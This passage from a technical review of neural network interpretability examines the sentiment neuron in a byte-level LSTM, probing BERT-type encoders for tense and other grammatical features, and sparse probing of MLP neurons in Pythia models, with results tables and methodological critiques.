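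The control was only partial. The paper prints five samples for each setting, and three of the five negative ones open with praise, including "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". The 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* states that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences. It suggests that this may be because the training data include more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Chada also found generated sentences that did not match the value he had set.

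Neither version measures how often the output matched the setting, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect may also not be unique to this unit. When Chada fixed a different unit, number 801, at −1, the network wrote that something was the greatest movie ever. This single sample is weak evidence that other units can affect the text in the same way.

### Text unlike product reviews

Radford and colleagues were open about how far their result depended on the training text. With all 4,096 units, the probe beat earlier systems on sentences from film reviews and Amazon reviews. On other tasks it did not:

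- In separating subjective from objective sentences it scored 94.6%, against 95.5% for the best system.
- In judging the polarity of opinion phrases it scored 88.5%, against 93.3%.
- In detecting paraphrases it scored 75.0%, against 77.4%.
- In rating how closely two image captions are related, its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with human ones, against 0.87.

The captions included sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which have little in common with product reviews.

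Yelp reviews are much closer to the training text, yet accuracy there levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many labels raised it by little more than one percentage point. With the full set of 598,000 reviews it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that only counts short word sequences. The paper attributes this to the difference in subject matter (hospitality and atmosphere matter for a restaurant but not for a phone charger), the simple probe, and the network's tendency to give most weight to the last few sentences.

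The unit itself suggests another reason why extra labels add little. Chada classified the Yelp reviews by whether the unit's value was above or below zero and got about 93.67% right, against 94.86% for his best linear probe on all the units. If one threshold gives most of the accuracy, a handful of labels is enough to find it. Chada describes his test as needing no labelled data, which is true of the threshold, but he had used Yelp labels to choose the unit from the 4,096.

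None of these tests shows whether the unit responds only to sentiment. The histogram covers only film reviews, so it would not reveal a second trigger that is rare in them. Neither the original team nor the re-examinations report a search of more varied text.

### Classifying without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the other units carry sentiment too. They trained new classifiers on three sets of units from the released network: all 4,096, all but the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

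| Test set | All units | Sentiment unit deleted | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit never lowers accuracy by more than 0.66 points, so the other units contain nearly all the sentiment information a classifier needs. Radford and colleagues drew their 2017 conclusion from IMDB, where the unit alone comes within a point of the full set (last column). On the three sets of shorter texts it falls about three points behind, which on the Treebank means about 40% more errors.

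Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most beat the sentiment unit on the Treebank. Only about 2% of such random samples from the 4,096 units would include the sentiment unit, so nearly all of these classifiers worked without it. Some other units also performed nearly as well on their own. These results rule out the strictest meaning of "localised", in which no other neuron does the same job. The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it took about a hundred typical units to match it.

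They go too far in suggesting that the unit can hurt classification. Their evidence is that deleting it raised accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76% to 91.87%, a difference of about two sentences in a test set of under 2,000. They also deleted every other unit in turn, and the best result was 92.15%. But that is the highest of some 4,000 attempts, a few of which would come out ahead by chance.

The deletion test has a more important limit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit's value from the classifier's input after the network had processed the whole text with the unit working normally. Each unit's gates depend on the state of all the units one step earlier, so other units could have got their sentiment information from the one later deleted. Testing whether the network depends on the unit would require holding it at zero while the network processes the text, then measuring how much worse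 the network predicts the next byte and whether sentiment can still be read from the other units. Neither Donnelly and Roegiest nor Radford and colleagues report that experiment.

Another test confirmed that the end of a text has a large influence. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and a similar drop there required ten added words. When the classifier instead received each unit's average over the whole text, one added word made almost no difference. However, the classifier then spread its weight over more units, so even in a single trained network, how far sentiment appears to sit in one unit depends on when one reads the units.

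### Training the network again

Because one trained network could have produced such a unit by luck, the 2018 version of the paper adds a second network, which differed only in how the team parameterised its weights. The second network's best unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the first network's. Donnelly and Roegiest also found one strongly predictive unit in their own retrained network, though its high values indicated negative rather than positive sentiment.

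Other groups got a less clean result. At the chip company NVIDIA, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, trained the same design on the same reviews and nearly matched the original accuracy with all the units. The documentation of NVIDIA's code, *sentiment discovery*, also covers single units. In its example an L1 probe used 107 of the 4,096, and the documentation lists five "top sentiment neurons" instead of one. Carvalho, in *concept neurons*, trained a standard LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million reviews and found one unit whose weight stood out, again with the sign reversed. The results on the Treebank can be compared directly, in percent:

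| Network | Units | All units | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, as tested by Donnelly and Roegiest | 4,096 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| *sentiment discovery* | 4,096 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Carvalho | 2,048 | 84.8 | 80 |

A network of this kind therefore forms a strong sentiment unit fairly reliably when trained on enough reviews, but the other units usually add three to five points.

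*Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (Denk, 2018) reports that networks trained on 200,000 reviews developed no sentiment unit, while larger networks trained on up to 20 million did. Results improved with more data and with more units. A network trained on 57,650 song lyrics had no unit for happy or sad mood. But in a preliminary run on only 23,220 emails, one unit identified spam with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% using all the units, so the amount of data can't be the only factor. Perhaps spam is easier to recognise than the mood of a song.

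Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, applied the method to piano music from video games, written as sequences of note, tempo and loudness symbols. The probe classified short passages as positive or negative with 89.83% accuracy and used 161 of 4,096 units, close to NVIDIA's 107. No single unit dominated, though. Several had large weights in each direction, and changing one of them could not control the mood of the music. Ferreira and Whitehead had to adjust the weights of all 161 together, using a search that keeps and recombines the best of many random changes. The probe then classified 84% of the pieces meant to be positive as positive, and 67% of those meant to be negative as negative. The network had learned from only 728 distinct pieces, so the shortage of data may explain the lack of a dominant unit just as well as the change from reviews to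 music does.

Grammatical features gave mixed results too. Carvalho trained another LSTM on Wikipedia articles and probed it for parts of speech. One unit stood out for the base form of verbs, but none did for adverbs. Identifying spaces between words took three units, which together were 97.8% accurate. With broad tags, probes limited to one unit per tag labelled 53% of the bytes correctly, compared with 87% for probes using all the units. With finer tags, which separate past-tense verbs from other verbs and plural nouns from singular ones, accuracy fell to 40% with one unit per tag and 84% with all the units. More categories make any labelling task harder, but the much larger drop for single units suggests that they were worse than the whole network at distinctions like tense.

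### Why the result was so clean

Radford and colleagues call this an open question and offer two guesses. One is that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews. A reviewer who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining, so a network that tracks sentiment predicts the rest of the text better. This guess fits the theory of which features get their own neuron. It also fits the failure on lyrics, where mood probably helps less in predicting the next character.

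The other guess concerns the LSTM's gates. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier words as a transformer can, so it makes sense for it to keep sentiment as one running value. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found such a value in recurrent networks trained on sentiment labels, where positive and negative words moved the network's state back and forth along a single line. But that line can run diagonally across thousands of units, so this doesn't explain why the value would be stored in a single unit.

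The gates could supply the missing step. Suppose a network stores positive sentiment equally on two units, as (0.7, 0.7), and that at each byte the first keeps its whole value while the second keeps 90%. After ten bytes that add nothing new, the state is (0.7, 0.24). The stored value has shrunk and changed direction, so the rest of the network would decode it incorrectly. Training could avoid this by matching the two forget gates at every step, but a single unit avoids it automatically because its value can fade without changing direction. None of these studies tested this explanation, for instance by training a recurrent network whose gates mix the units. The gates also can't be sufficient, because the music network had them too.

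The two peaks also look cleanly separated partly because the two-class Treebank leaves out more than 2,000 neutral sentences, which are the most likely to fall between them. On the five-grade version, which runs from very negative to very positive, even the full set of 4,096 units reached only 52.9%.

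## How many dimensions carry tense in BERT-type models

In Carvalho's recurrent network, single units were much worse than the whole network at fine distinctions such as past-tense verbs versus other verbs. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups asked how many units would be enough in BERT and related encoders. An encoder reads a whole sentence at once and gives each word a vector that depends on the words on both sides. BERT learns to do this by filling in missing words, and the vectors in its base version have 768 coordinates at each layer.

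The papers call these coordinates neurons, but this report calls them dimensions because BERT doesn't apply a nonlinearity to each one individually. Later work has largely turned to MLP neurons. The counts from this period are now mostly of historical interest, but the methods and the objections to them still matter for newer studies.

### Ranking by the weights of a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced a method they call linguistic correlation analysis. Their models were LSTMs that translated sentences or predicted the next word, so the units were neurons in the strict sense. The method has four steps:

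1. Run labelled sentences through the model and record the vector z of each word.
2. Train a linear probe with one weight for every pair of label and unit. It gives label l the probability P(l | z) = exp(θₗ·z) / Σₘ exp(θₘ·z), and training minimises the logistic loss plus the elastic-net penalty.
3. For each label, sort the units by the absolute size of their weights, and take units from the top until they hold a small share of the label's total.
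4. Raise that share gradually, adding new units to the end of the ranking as they come in.

For example, if four units have weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for past tense, the first accounts for 50% of the total absolute weight and the first two for 80%.

One highly ranked unit had strongly positive activations on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and a strongly negative activation on "misappropriated". Dalvi and colleagues describe the verbs with negative activations as past tense, although "misappropriated" is a participle in their example ("funds misappropriated under the Qadhafi regime"). Present and past forms lay at opposite ends of one axis, as the toy networks would suggest for mutually exclusive features.

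Most categories were less compact. Verbs and nouns took several dozen units each, while the names of months took only a couple. A probe trained on all the units of a translation model predicted English part-of-speech tags with 93.5% accuracy. Retrained on the top-ranked tenth of the units, it reached 89.1%, but the bottom tenth still gave 80.6%, so the information was concentrated in the top units but not confined to them. However, giving every word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, so much of the probe's accuracy may have come just from recognising words.

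Durrani and colleagues then applied the method to BERT. They joined the vectors from all 13 layers (counting the input embeddings) into one vector of 9,984 dimensions, and added the top-ranked dimensions 1% at a time until a retrained probe came within half a point of the probe that used all of them. Part-of-speech tagging took about 400 dimensions and reached 95.9% accuracy, against 96.0% for the full set. Assigning each word a detailed syntactic role took 1,500. The part-of-speech tags distinguish past from present verbs, but the 400 dimensions cover the whole tag set, not just tense.

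### Selecting dimensions one at a time

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, studied each grammatical category separately. They call the aim intrinsic probing: finding out where in a vector the information is, and not only whether it is there. For a category such as tense, they look for the set C of at most k dimensions that maximises

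Σₙ log p(vₙ | hₙ restricted to C)

where hₙ is the vector of word n in held-out text and vₙ is its correct value, such as past. The sum is high when a probe that receives only the dimensions in C gives the correct values high probabilities.

There are too many sets of dimensions to try them all. A BERT vector has 294,528 pairs of dimensions, about 75 million triples, more than 10²² sets of ten, and 2⁷⁶⁸ sets in all. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always succeeds. The usual substitute is a greedy search, which takes the best single dimension, then the dimension that helps most when added to the first, and so on. But if every candidate needs a newly trained probe, choosing 50 dimensions still means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

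Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by assuming that the vectors for each value follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probe:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

Restricting the probe to a set of dimensions requires deleting the entries for all other dimensions from its means and covariances. Suppose one dimension averages 0.4 on past-tense verbs and −0.2 on present-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both, and the tenses are equally common. A value of 0.4 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under past tense as under present, so the probe assigns past tense a probability of 0.88. Scoring another dimension, or a pair, uses the same kind of calculation and requires no training.

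The weak point is the assumption, because some dimensions are far from Gaussian. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, therefore made ordinary linear probes usable for the search. They treat the set C as an unknown and sum over it:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | h, C) p(C)

This sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

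E_q[log p(v, C | h)] + H(q)

Here q is a distribution over sets that the method learns along with the probe, E_q is an average over sets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which rewards variety in the draws. In the simpler version, dimension d enters a set with probability w_d / (1 + w_d), independently of the others. At each training step, the method draws five sets, zeroes the dimensions outside each one, and adjusts the probe. The trained probe works tolerably on any subset, so the greedy search can use the same weights throughout. For English number, this took minutes, while retraining took hours.

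Sharing weights reduces how much information the new probe recovers. On random sets of 50 dimensions, its better version recovered 21% of the available information on average, compared with 36% for probes retrained on each set. It was still much more stable than the Gaussian probe, whose estimates collapsed when given many dimensions.

### Thirty-five dimensions, with many substitutes

Both papers measure success mainly by normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a value that the chosen dimensions remove:

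[H(V) − H(V | h_C)] / H(V)

Normalised mutual information is 0 when the vector gives no information about the feature's value and 1 when it fully determines the value. Any probe gives only a lower bound, since a better one might extract more information. Accuracy can be misleading. In Latin, the Gaussian probe averaged 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value was just as accurate, and the mutual information was about zero.

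Across 36 languages and all the categories they tested, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 dimensions in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough, and further ones added little. For fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, about 10 were enough. FastText vectors have only 300 dimensions, so the proportions are closer than the counts, at 4.6% for BERT and 3.3% for fastText. The best two fastText dimensions removed 31% of the uncertainty, about twice as much as BERT's best two, but with 50 dimensions the gap was only five percentage points.

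The best two BERT dimensions for English tense largely separated past from present, and the best two fastText dimensions separated them more cleanly. With 50 dimensions, fastText still carried more information than BERT about most categories, including tense, but less about number, gender and animacy. A plausible reason is that an English verb usually shows its tense in its own form, while its number often depends on the subject. "Make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but fastText gives it the same vector in both.

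Results also differed by language. BERT's best two dimensions held more information than fastText's only in the Indic languages. Stańczak and colleagues found gender easier to read in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. In Russian and Polish, the information was also spread over more dimensions. According to *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), how well a probe recovers a category depends on how directly the language marks it. German case is difficult to recover because nouns rarely show it and the articles that do also mark gender. The number of dimensions that carry a category therefore partly reflects the language's grammar.

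Stańczak and colleagues also tested randomly chosen dimensions, and the results suggest that the other 733 dimensions carry some grammar too. The table gives averages for probes retrained on each random set. The averages cover one category in each of six languages, and that category is tense for Polish and Finnish.

| Random dimensions | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
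| Information recovered | 10% | 36% | 52% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 75% | 80% | 89% | 93% | 94% |

A hundred arbitrary dimensions thus held nearly two thirds of the information in the full vector. A few dozen well-chosen dimensions are sufficient but far from necessary, so tense is not localised in the strictest sense, as was also the case for sentiment and the sentiment unit.

### The same dimensions in other languages

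A multilingual model could use the same dimensions for past tense in Spanish and Finnish, or different ones. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) compared the 50 most informative last-layer dimensions for 14 categories in 43 languages, using multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, a later encoder. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these dimensions, or ten out of 50. Chance alone would give about three in a 768-dimensional model. The table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant.

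| Category | Pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Tense ranks near the bottom for overlap between languages in all three models. Overlap tended to be lower for categories with many possible values, but tense seldom has more than three in these data. Perhaps it matters more that languages divide up time differently, whereas singular and plural mean much the same everywhere. Related languages shared more dimensions, as did languages with more training text. Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less overlap, which fits the table's results for tense and gender but not number.

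The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the method. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked dimensions without a probe, by how much their average value differs between, for example, singular and plural words. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number, compared with 13 expected by chance. They found almost no overlap between languages with the Gaussian method's ranking. That method uses a greedy search, which, like an L1 probe, tends to take only one of two near-duplicate dimensions, and the choice can depend on noise. Low overlap between two greedy selections is therefore weak evidence that two languages use different dimensions.

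### Good probes with bad rankings

Antverg and Belinkov mainly criticise earlier studies for using the same probe to rank the dimensions and to judge the ranking. High accuracy could then come from a good ranking or just from a powerful probe. To separate the two, they tested the linear and Gaussian probes with each other's rankings, the probe-free ranking, a random ranking, and every ranking in reverse, across 156 combinations of language, category and layer.

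In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones, and random ones beat reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian probe with a random or even reversed ranking sometimes beat the linear probe with its own best dimensions, and vice versa. In those cases, comparing accuracies alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about which dimensions matter.

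Antverg and Belinkov found the rankings informative when they held the probe fixed. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own when it could use only a few dimensions, but its own ranking worked better when the probe could use many. This suggests that greedy selection finds a few strong dimensions but misses others, so 35 may be too low a count of the dimensions that carry a category.

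They also object that a probe finds information whether or not the model uses it. To test whether BERT uses it, they shifted a word's top-ranked dimensions from their average for one tense towards their average for the other, then ran the rest of the model. They counted a change from "makes" to "made" as a success, but not a change to "make" or another verb. In the last layer, success for English tense levelled off at 46% with 30 dimensions for the probe-free ranking, 51% with 60 for the ranking by linear-probe weights, and 41% with 120 for the Gaussian ranking. The Gaussian ranking was the best at picking small sets for prediction, yet it needed the most dimensions to change the output. For English number, the highest success rate was 17%.

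### Probes that memorise words

A probe that can recognise individual words could learn from its training labels that "walked" is past and "walks" is present, even if the model represented only the words and not their tense. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for words. The task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it for every occurrence, so "walked" might always have label 7 and "jumped" label 31. No linguistic rule connects the words to their labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

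They tested probes for part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a recurrent encoder from just before BERT.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal.

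Durrani and colleagues ran this check on their own selections. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 with all 9,984 dimensions to 31.7 with the chosen 400. Accuracy on the control task fell from about 82% to 64%, while accuracy on the real task barely changed, so the extra dimensions seem to have helped mainly with memorising. The comparison somewhat favours the real task, because they chose the 400 dimensions for that task and did not select a separate 400 for the control task. Antverg and Belinkov found the Gaussian probe less selective than the linear probe in every combination once the probes had enough dimensions, so memorisation may explain part of the Gaussian probe's high accuracy.

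Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues address this more directly by splitting their data so that no verb appears in both the training and test text, in any of its forms. Memorising "walked" therefore doesn't help a probe with "jumped". But BERT breaks less common words into pieces, so the ending "-ed" can still appear in both sets. A dimension that detects this ending would look like a tense dimension, and this kind of test can hardly distinguish the two because the labels mostly follow word forms.

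Control tasks have critics as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they ignore context, since a control task always gives "love" the same label even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared the least selective of those compared on a control task, but the most selective on the paper's other evidence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, a measure that penalises labels that are hard to learn. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes in 2026.

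### Dimensions or directions

None of these checks deals with the choice of coordinates. English tense has only two values, so a linear probe on all 768 dimensions reads it along a single direction. If we rotated the space so that this direction became an axis, one dimension would be enough for everything the probe can read about tense. The figure of 35 therefore measures how tense directions lie relative to BERT's axes, which have little significance in the model's design. BERT's separate rescaling of each coordinate at the end of every layer and the Adam optimiser make the axes slightly less arbitrary, but both effects are much weaker than that of a nonlinearity on each unit.

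The best dimensions beat random ones, but they would do so even if tense were not localised to individual neurons. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction has about a third of its squared length in its 50 largest coordinates, whereas 50 coordinates chosen at random hold 6.5% on average. Some dimensions would therefore look like tense specialists in any coordinate system. Overlap between languages has the same problem. If Spanish and French represent plural along the same direction, their largest coordinates will match in any coordinate system, so the overlap is evidence of shared directions, not shared neurons. None of these studies reports the better test, which is to rotate the vectors at random and see whether tense then needs many more than 35 dimensions.

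Later work avoids much of the problem by studying MLP neurons, whose axes matter. Arora and colleagues examined 500 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose the verb after phrases like "the secretaries near the cars". Neurons in the middle layers tracked the grammatical number of the first noun, and neurons in the last layers, active at "cars", tracked the number of the coming verb. One late neuron fires before forms of "be" in any language. Another responds in one direction to the English pronoun "it" and in the opposite direction to various Russian nouns and pronouns, so it mixes grammar with the language of the text.

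## Probes limited to a few neurons in generative language models

Gurnee and colleagues also probed MLP neurons, using seven generative models from the Pythia family. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers looked for more than 100 features in ten groups, including parts of speech, verb forms, natural and programming languages, two-word expressions and facts about people. For each feature, they measured how well a single neuron could detect it and how much detection improved when they added more neurons from the same layer.

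### Choosing the neurons

A k-sparse probe learns weights for only k neurons, so the researcher has to choose them first. The quickest method, which Antverg and Belinkov used for their probe-free ranking, is to compare each neuron's mean activation on the two classes, but this ignores how much each neuron varies. Suppose neuron A averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.5 on other verbs, with a standard deviation of 1, while neuron B averages 0.2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A has the larger mean difference, but only B separates the tenses well. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. Mutual information also accounts for spread, and it can detect neurons whose distributions differ even when their averages are equal.

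All these scores are computed for each neuron separately, so ranking by them can select eight neurons that carry the same information. Other methods evaluate neurons jointly. L1 ranking trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. Adaptive thresholding trains an elastic-net probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrains on the rest, repeating until k neurons are left.

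Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k neurons. It solves a simplified version of the problem to get an upper limit on how good any such set could be, then adds constraints that tighten this limit until the best set found reaches it. This proves that no better set exists among the neurons searched. To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference. These still allow 537 million sets of eight, and the search often hit its one-minute time limit at larger k.

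They trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons for every selection method. Differences in score therefore come from the choice of neurons, which addresses Antverg and Belinkov's complaint that earlier studies confused a good ranking with a powerful probe. The table gives F1 scores for the best layer, averaged over all models and features.

| Method | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 | Running time (seconds) |
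|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 32 |
| L1 ranking | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 53 |

The method used to choose neurons hardly affects the score. L1 ranking is slightly better for eight neurons and slightly worse for one, because the neuron with the largest weight in a joint probe need not be the one that works best alone. Choosing neurons rather than taking them at random makes a much larger difference, since one chosen neuron scores higher than eight random ones.

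A neuron picked at random from the whole model would probably score lower than the 0.57 reported for random neurons. Before every experiment, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference, so the random neurons probably came from this group. They also used the score from the best layer, which gave the random neurons 6 to 32 chances to score well, depending on the model.

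### What an F1 of 0.83 means

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a test set contains 1,000 verbs, 200 of them in the past tense. A neuron that fires on 180 of the past-tense verbs and 54 of the others has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 180/234 = 0.77. Its F1 is 0.83, the average for one well-chosen neuron. An F1 of 0.57 could mean that a neuron fires on 140 of the past-tense verbs and 149 of the others. A neuron that fired on every verb would have an F1 of 0.33.

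These numbers depend on how common the feature is in the test set. In most of the study's datasets, 10% to 26% of the examples were positive. If only 2% of the verbs were in the past tense, and the neuron fired on past-tense and other verbs at the same rates as before, its precision would be 0.21 and its F1 would be 0.35. An average F1 of 0.83 is therefore compatible with a neuron that fires mostly on something else in ordinary text.

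Past tense is one of 22 features in the study's morphology group, which uses about 281,000 tokens of English web text. The tables report only averages, so past tense has no separate score. Its negative examples were all verbs, so a neuron has to distinguish tenses to score well. If the negatives had been random tokens, a neuron that fired on every verb could have scored fairly well. But the test doesn't measure how a neuron responds to words that aren't verbs, so one that also fired on "yesterday", or on the names of chemical elements, would score just as well. A high score would therefore support the claim that the neuron predicts tense among verbs, but not that it responds to nothing else.

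### A neuron that nearly matches the passive

Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined into one score. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower than the label.

In Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 8 that fires on all the passive verbs in their data, but also on prepositions next to them and on past participles that modify a noun. It would fire on "built" and probably on "by" in "the house was built by monks", and again on "built" in "the house built by monks". One could reasonably call the second "built" passive too, so some of the neuron's apparent errors may reflect a disagreement about what counts as passive. The preposition is harder to explain this way, though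 it often introduces whoever performed the action.

A neuron in layer 9 of the same model has the opposite profile as a verb detector. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, plural verbs at the head of a sentence, or some participles. Both neurons seem to follow grammatical rules, though neither matches a traditional grammatical category. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a model to divide language in ways familiar to people.

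The output weights of some neurons help show what those neurons do. Multiplying these weights by the matrix that turns the final residual vector into token scores shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence raise the scores of most capitalised words and lower those of most lower-case ones. The exceptions include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help produce web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

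### Shared neurons for two-word expressions

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each expression, they collected 2,000 passages ending in it, 4,000 ending in the same first word with a different second word, and 4,000 ending in the same second word with a different first word. Many single neurons separated the expression from the other passages almost perfectly, but some no longer looked perfect when the researchers examined more text.

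The same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases across 300 million tokens of varied text. One neuron in the smallest model fired both on "factors" in "prime factors" and on part of "International Coven". Some of the unrelated phrases activated a neuron more strongly than the expression the researchers had searched for.

The model can still identify the expression by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer fire on "social security", but each also fires on a different set of other phrases. The sum of their activations is therefore highest for "social security" and separates it almost perfectly from everything else. The theory of superposition predicts this kind of overlap for rare features that exclude one another, as two-word expressions do because a token can't complete two different ones at once. Gurnee and colleagues call this the first example of superposition among neurons in a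 real language model.

They also ran the rotation test that the BERT studies lacked. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, they multiplied the activations by random matrices and compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons were better at detecting two-word expressions, so even heavily shared neurons align with features more than arbitrary directions do. The test did not cover other features, such as tense or number.

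In more recent models too, a neuron can score well on a probe without being dedicated to the feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random passage with the phrase gave a higher value than a random passage without it 98.8% of the time. Yet the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, so the neurons responded reliably to the phrase but more strongly to something else. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token, the top passage contained the phrase more often, for 20.1% of the phrases. This fits the idea that features share neurons because models have too few of them.

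### Apparently dedicated neurons for French and Go

The best candidates for dedicated neurons track the kind of text rather than individual words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for them by averaging each neuron's activation over a whole passage and training probes to predict the passage's language or source. Averaging can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. One neuron fired on nearly all French tokens, and another on passages from US patents. A neuron in Pythia-1B fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

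Such neurons could help the model decide what an ambiguous token means. Whether a passage is in French affects almost every prediction in it, so the feature may be worth a neuron of its own. It is also difficult to represent in neurons shared with other features. The evidence for French builds up gradually over many words, unlike a phrase such as "social security", which is either present or not, so a weak signal from French would be easy to confuse with interference from another feature.

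Tense falls between these cases. It is common and useful, like the language of a passage, but it belongs to single words, like the second half of a two-word expression. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the shared neurons in early layers and most of the context neurons in middle layers. Their results therefore don't show which pattern tense follows.

A related difficulty arises when one neuron performs badly but several perform well together. This could mean that the neurons are shared, but there are two other explanations:

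- The feature may be a union. The researchers found separate neurons for players of different sports, and only one of them fired for any given athlete. Together, they detect athletes. On closer inspection, most responded to anything connected with the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.
- The feature may be a combination. "Living female footballer" could need one neuron for each part of the description, so a probe would need all three even if each neuron responded to only one thing.

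The same could happen with tense. A model might have one neuron for "-ed" forms and another for irregular ones, or it might detect a past participle by combining a neuron for participles with one for past forms. A probe would need two neurons in either case, even though none of these neurons is polysemantic.

### Larger models

To see how these patterns change with model size, Gurnee and colleagues reduced k from 256 to 1 in all seven models. For programming languages and facts about people, probes needed fewer neurons in the larger models. For parts of speech and two-word expressions, the results hardly changed between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A few simple text properties were easier to detect with few neurons in the smallest models.

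They suggest two processes. The first is that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness. Knowing whether a word is a noun or a verb improves so many predictions that even the smallest model learns it, so extra neurons make little difference. Someone's occupation is useful much less often, and only a large model has enough neurons to dedicate one to it. The second is splitting. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for shouting online. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the larger model, although each neuron is more specific.

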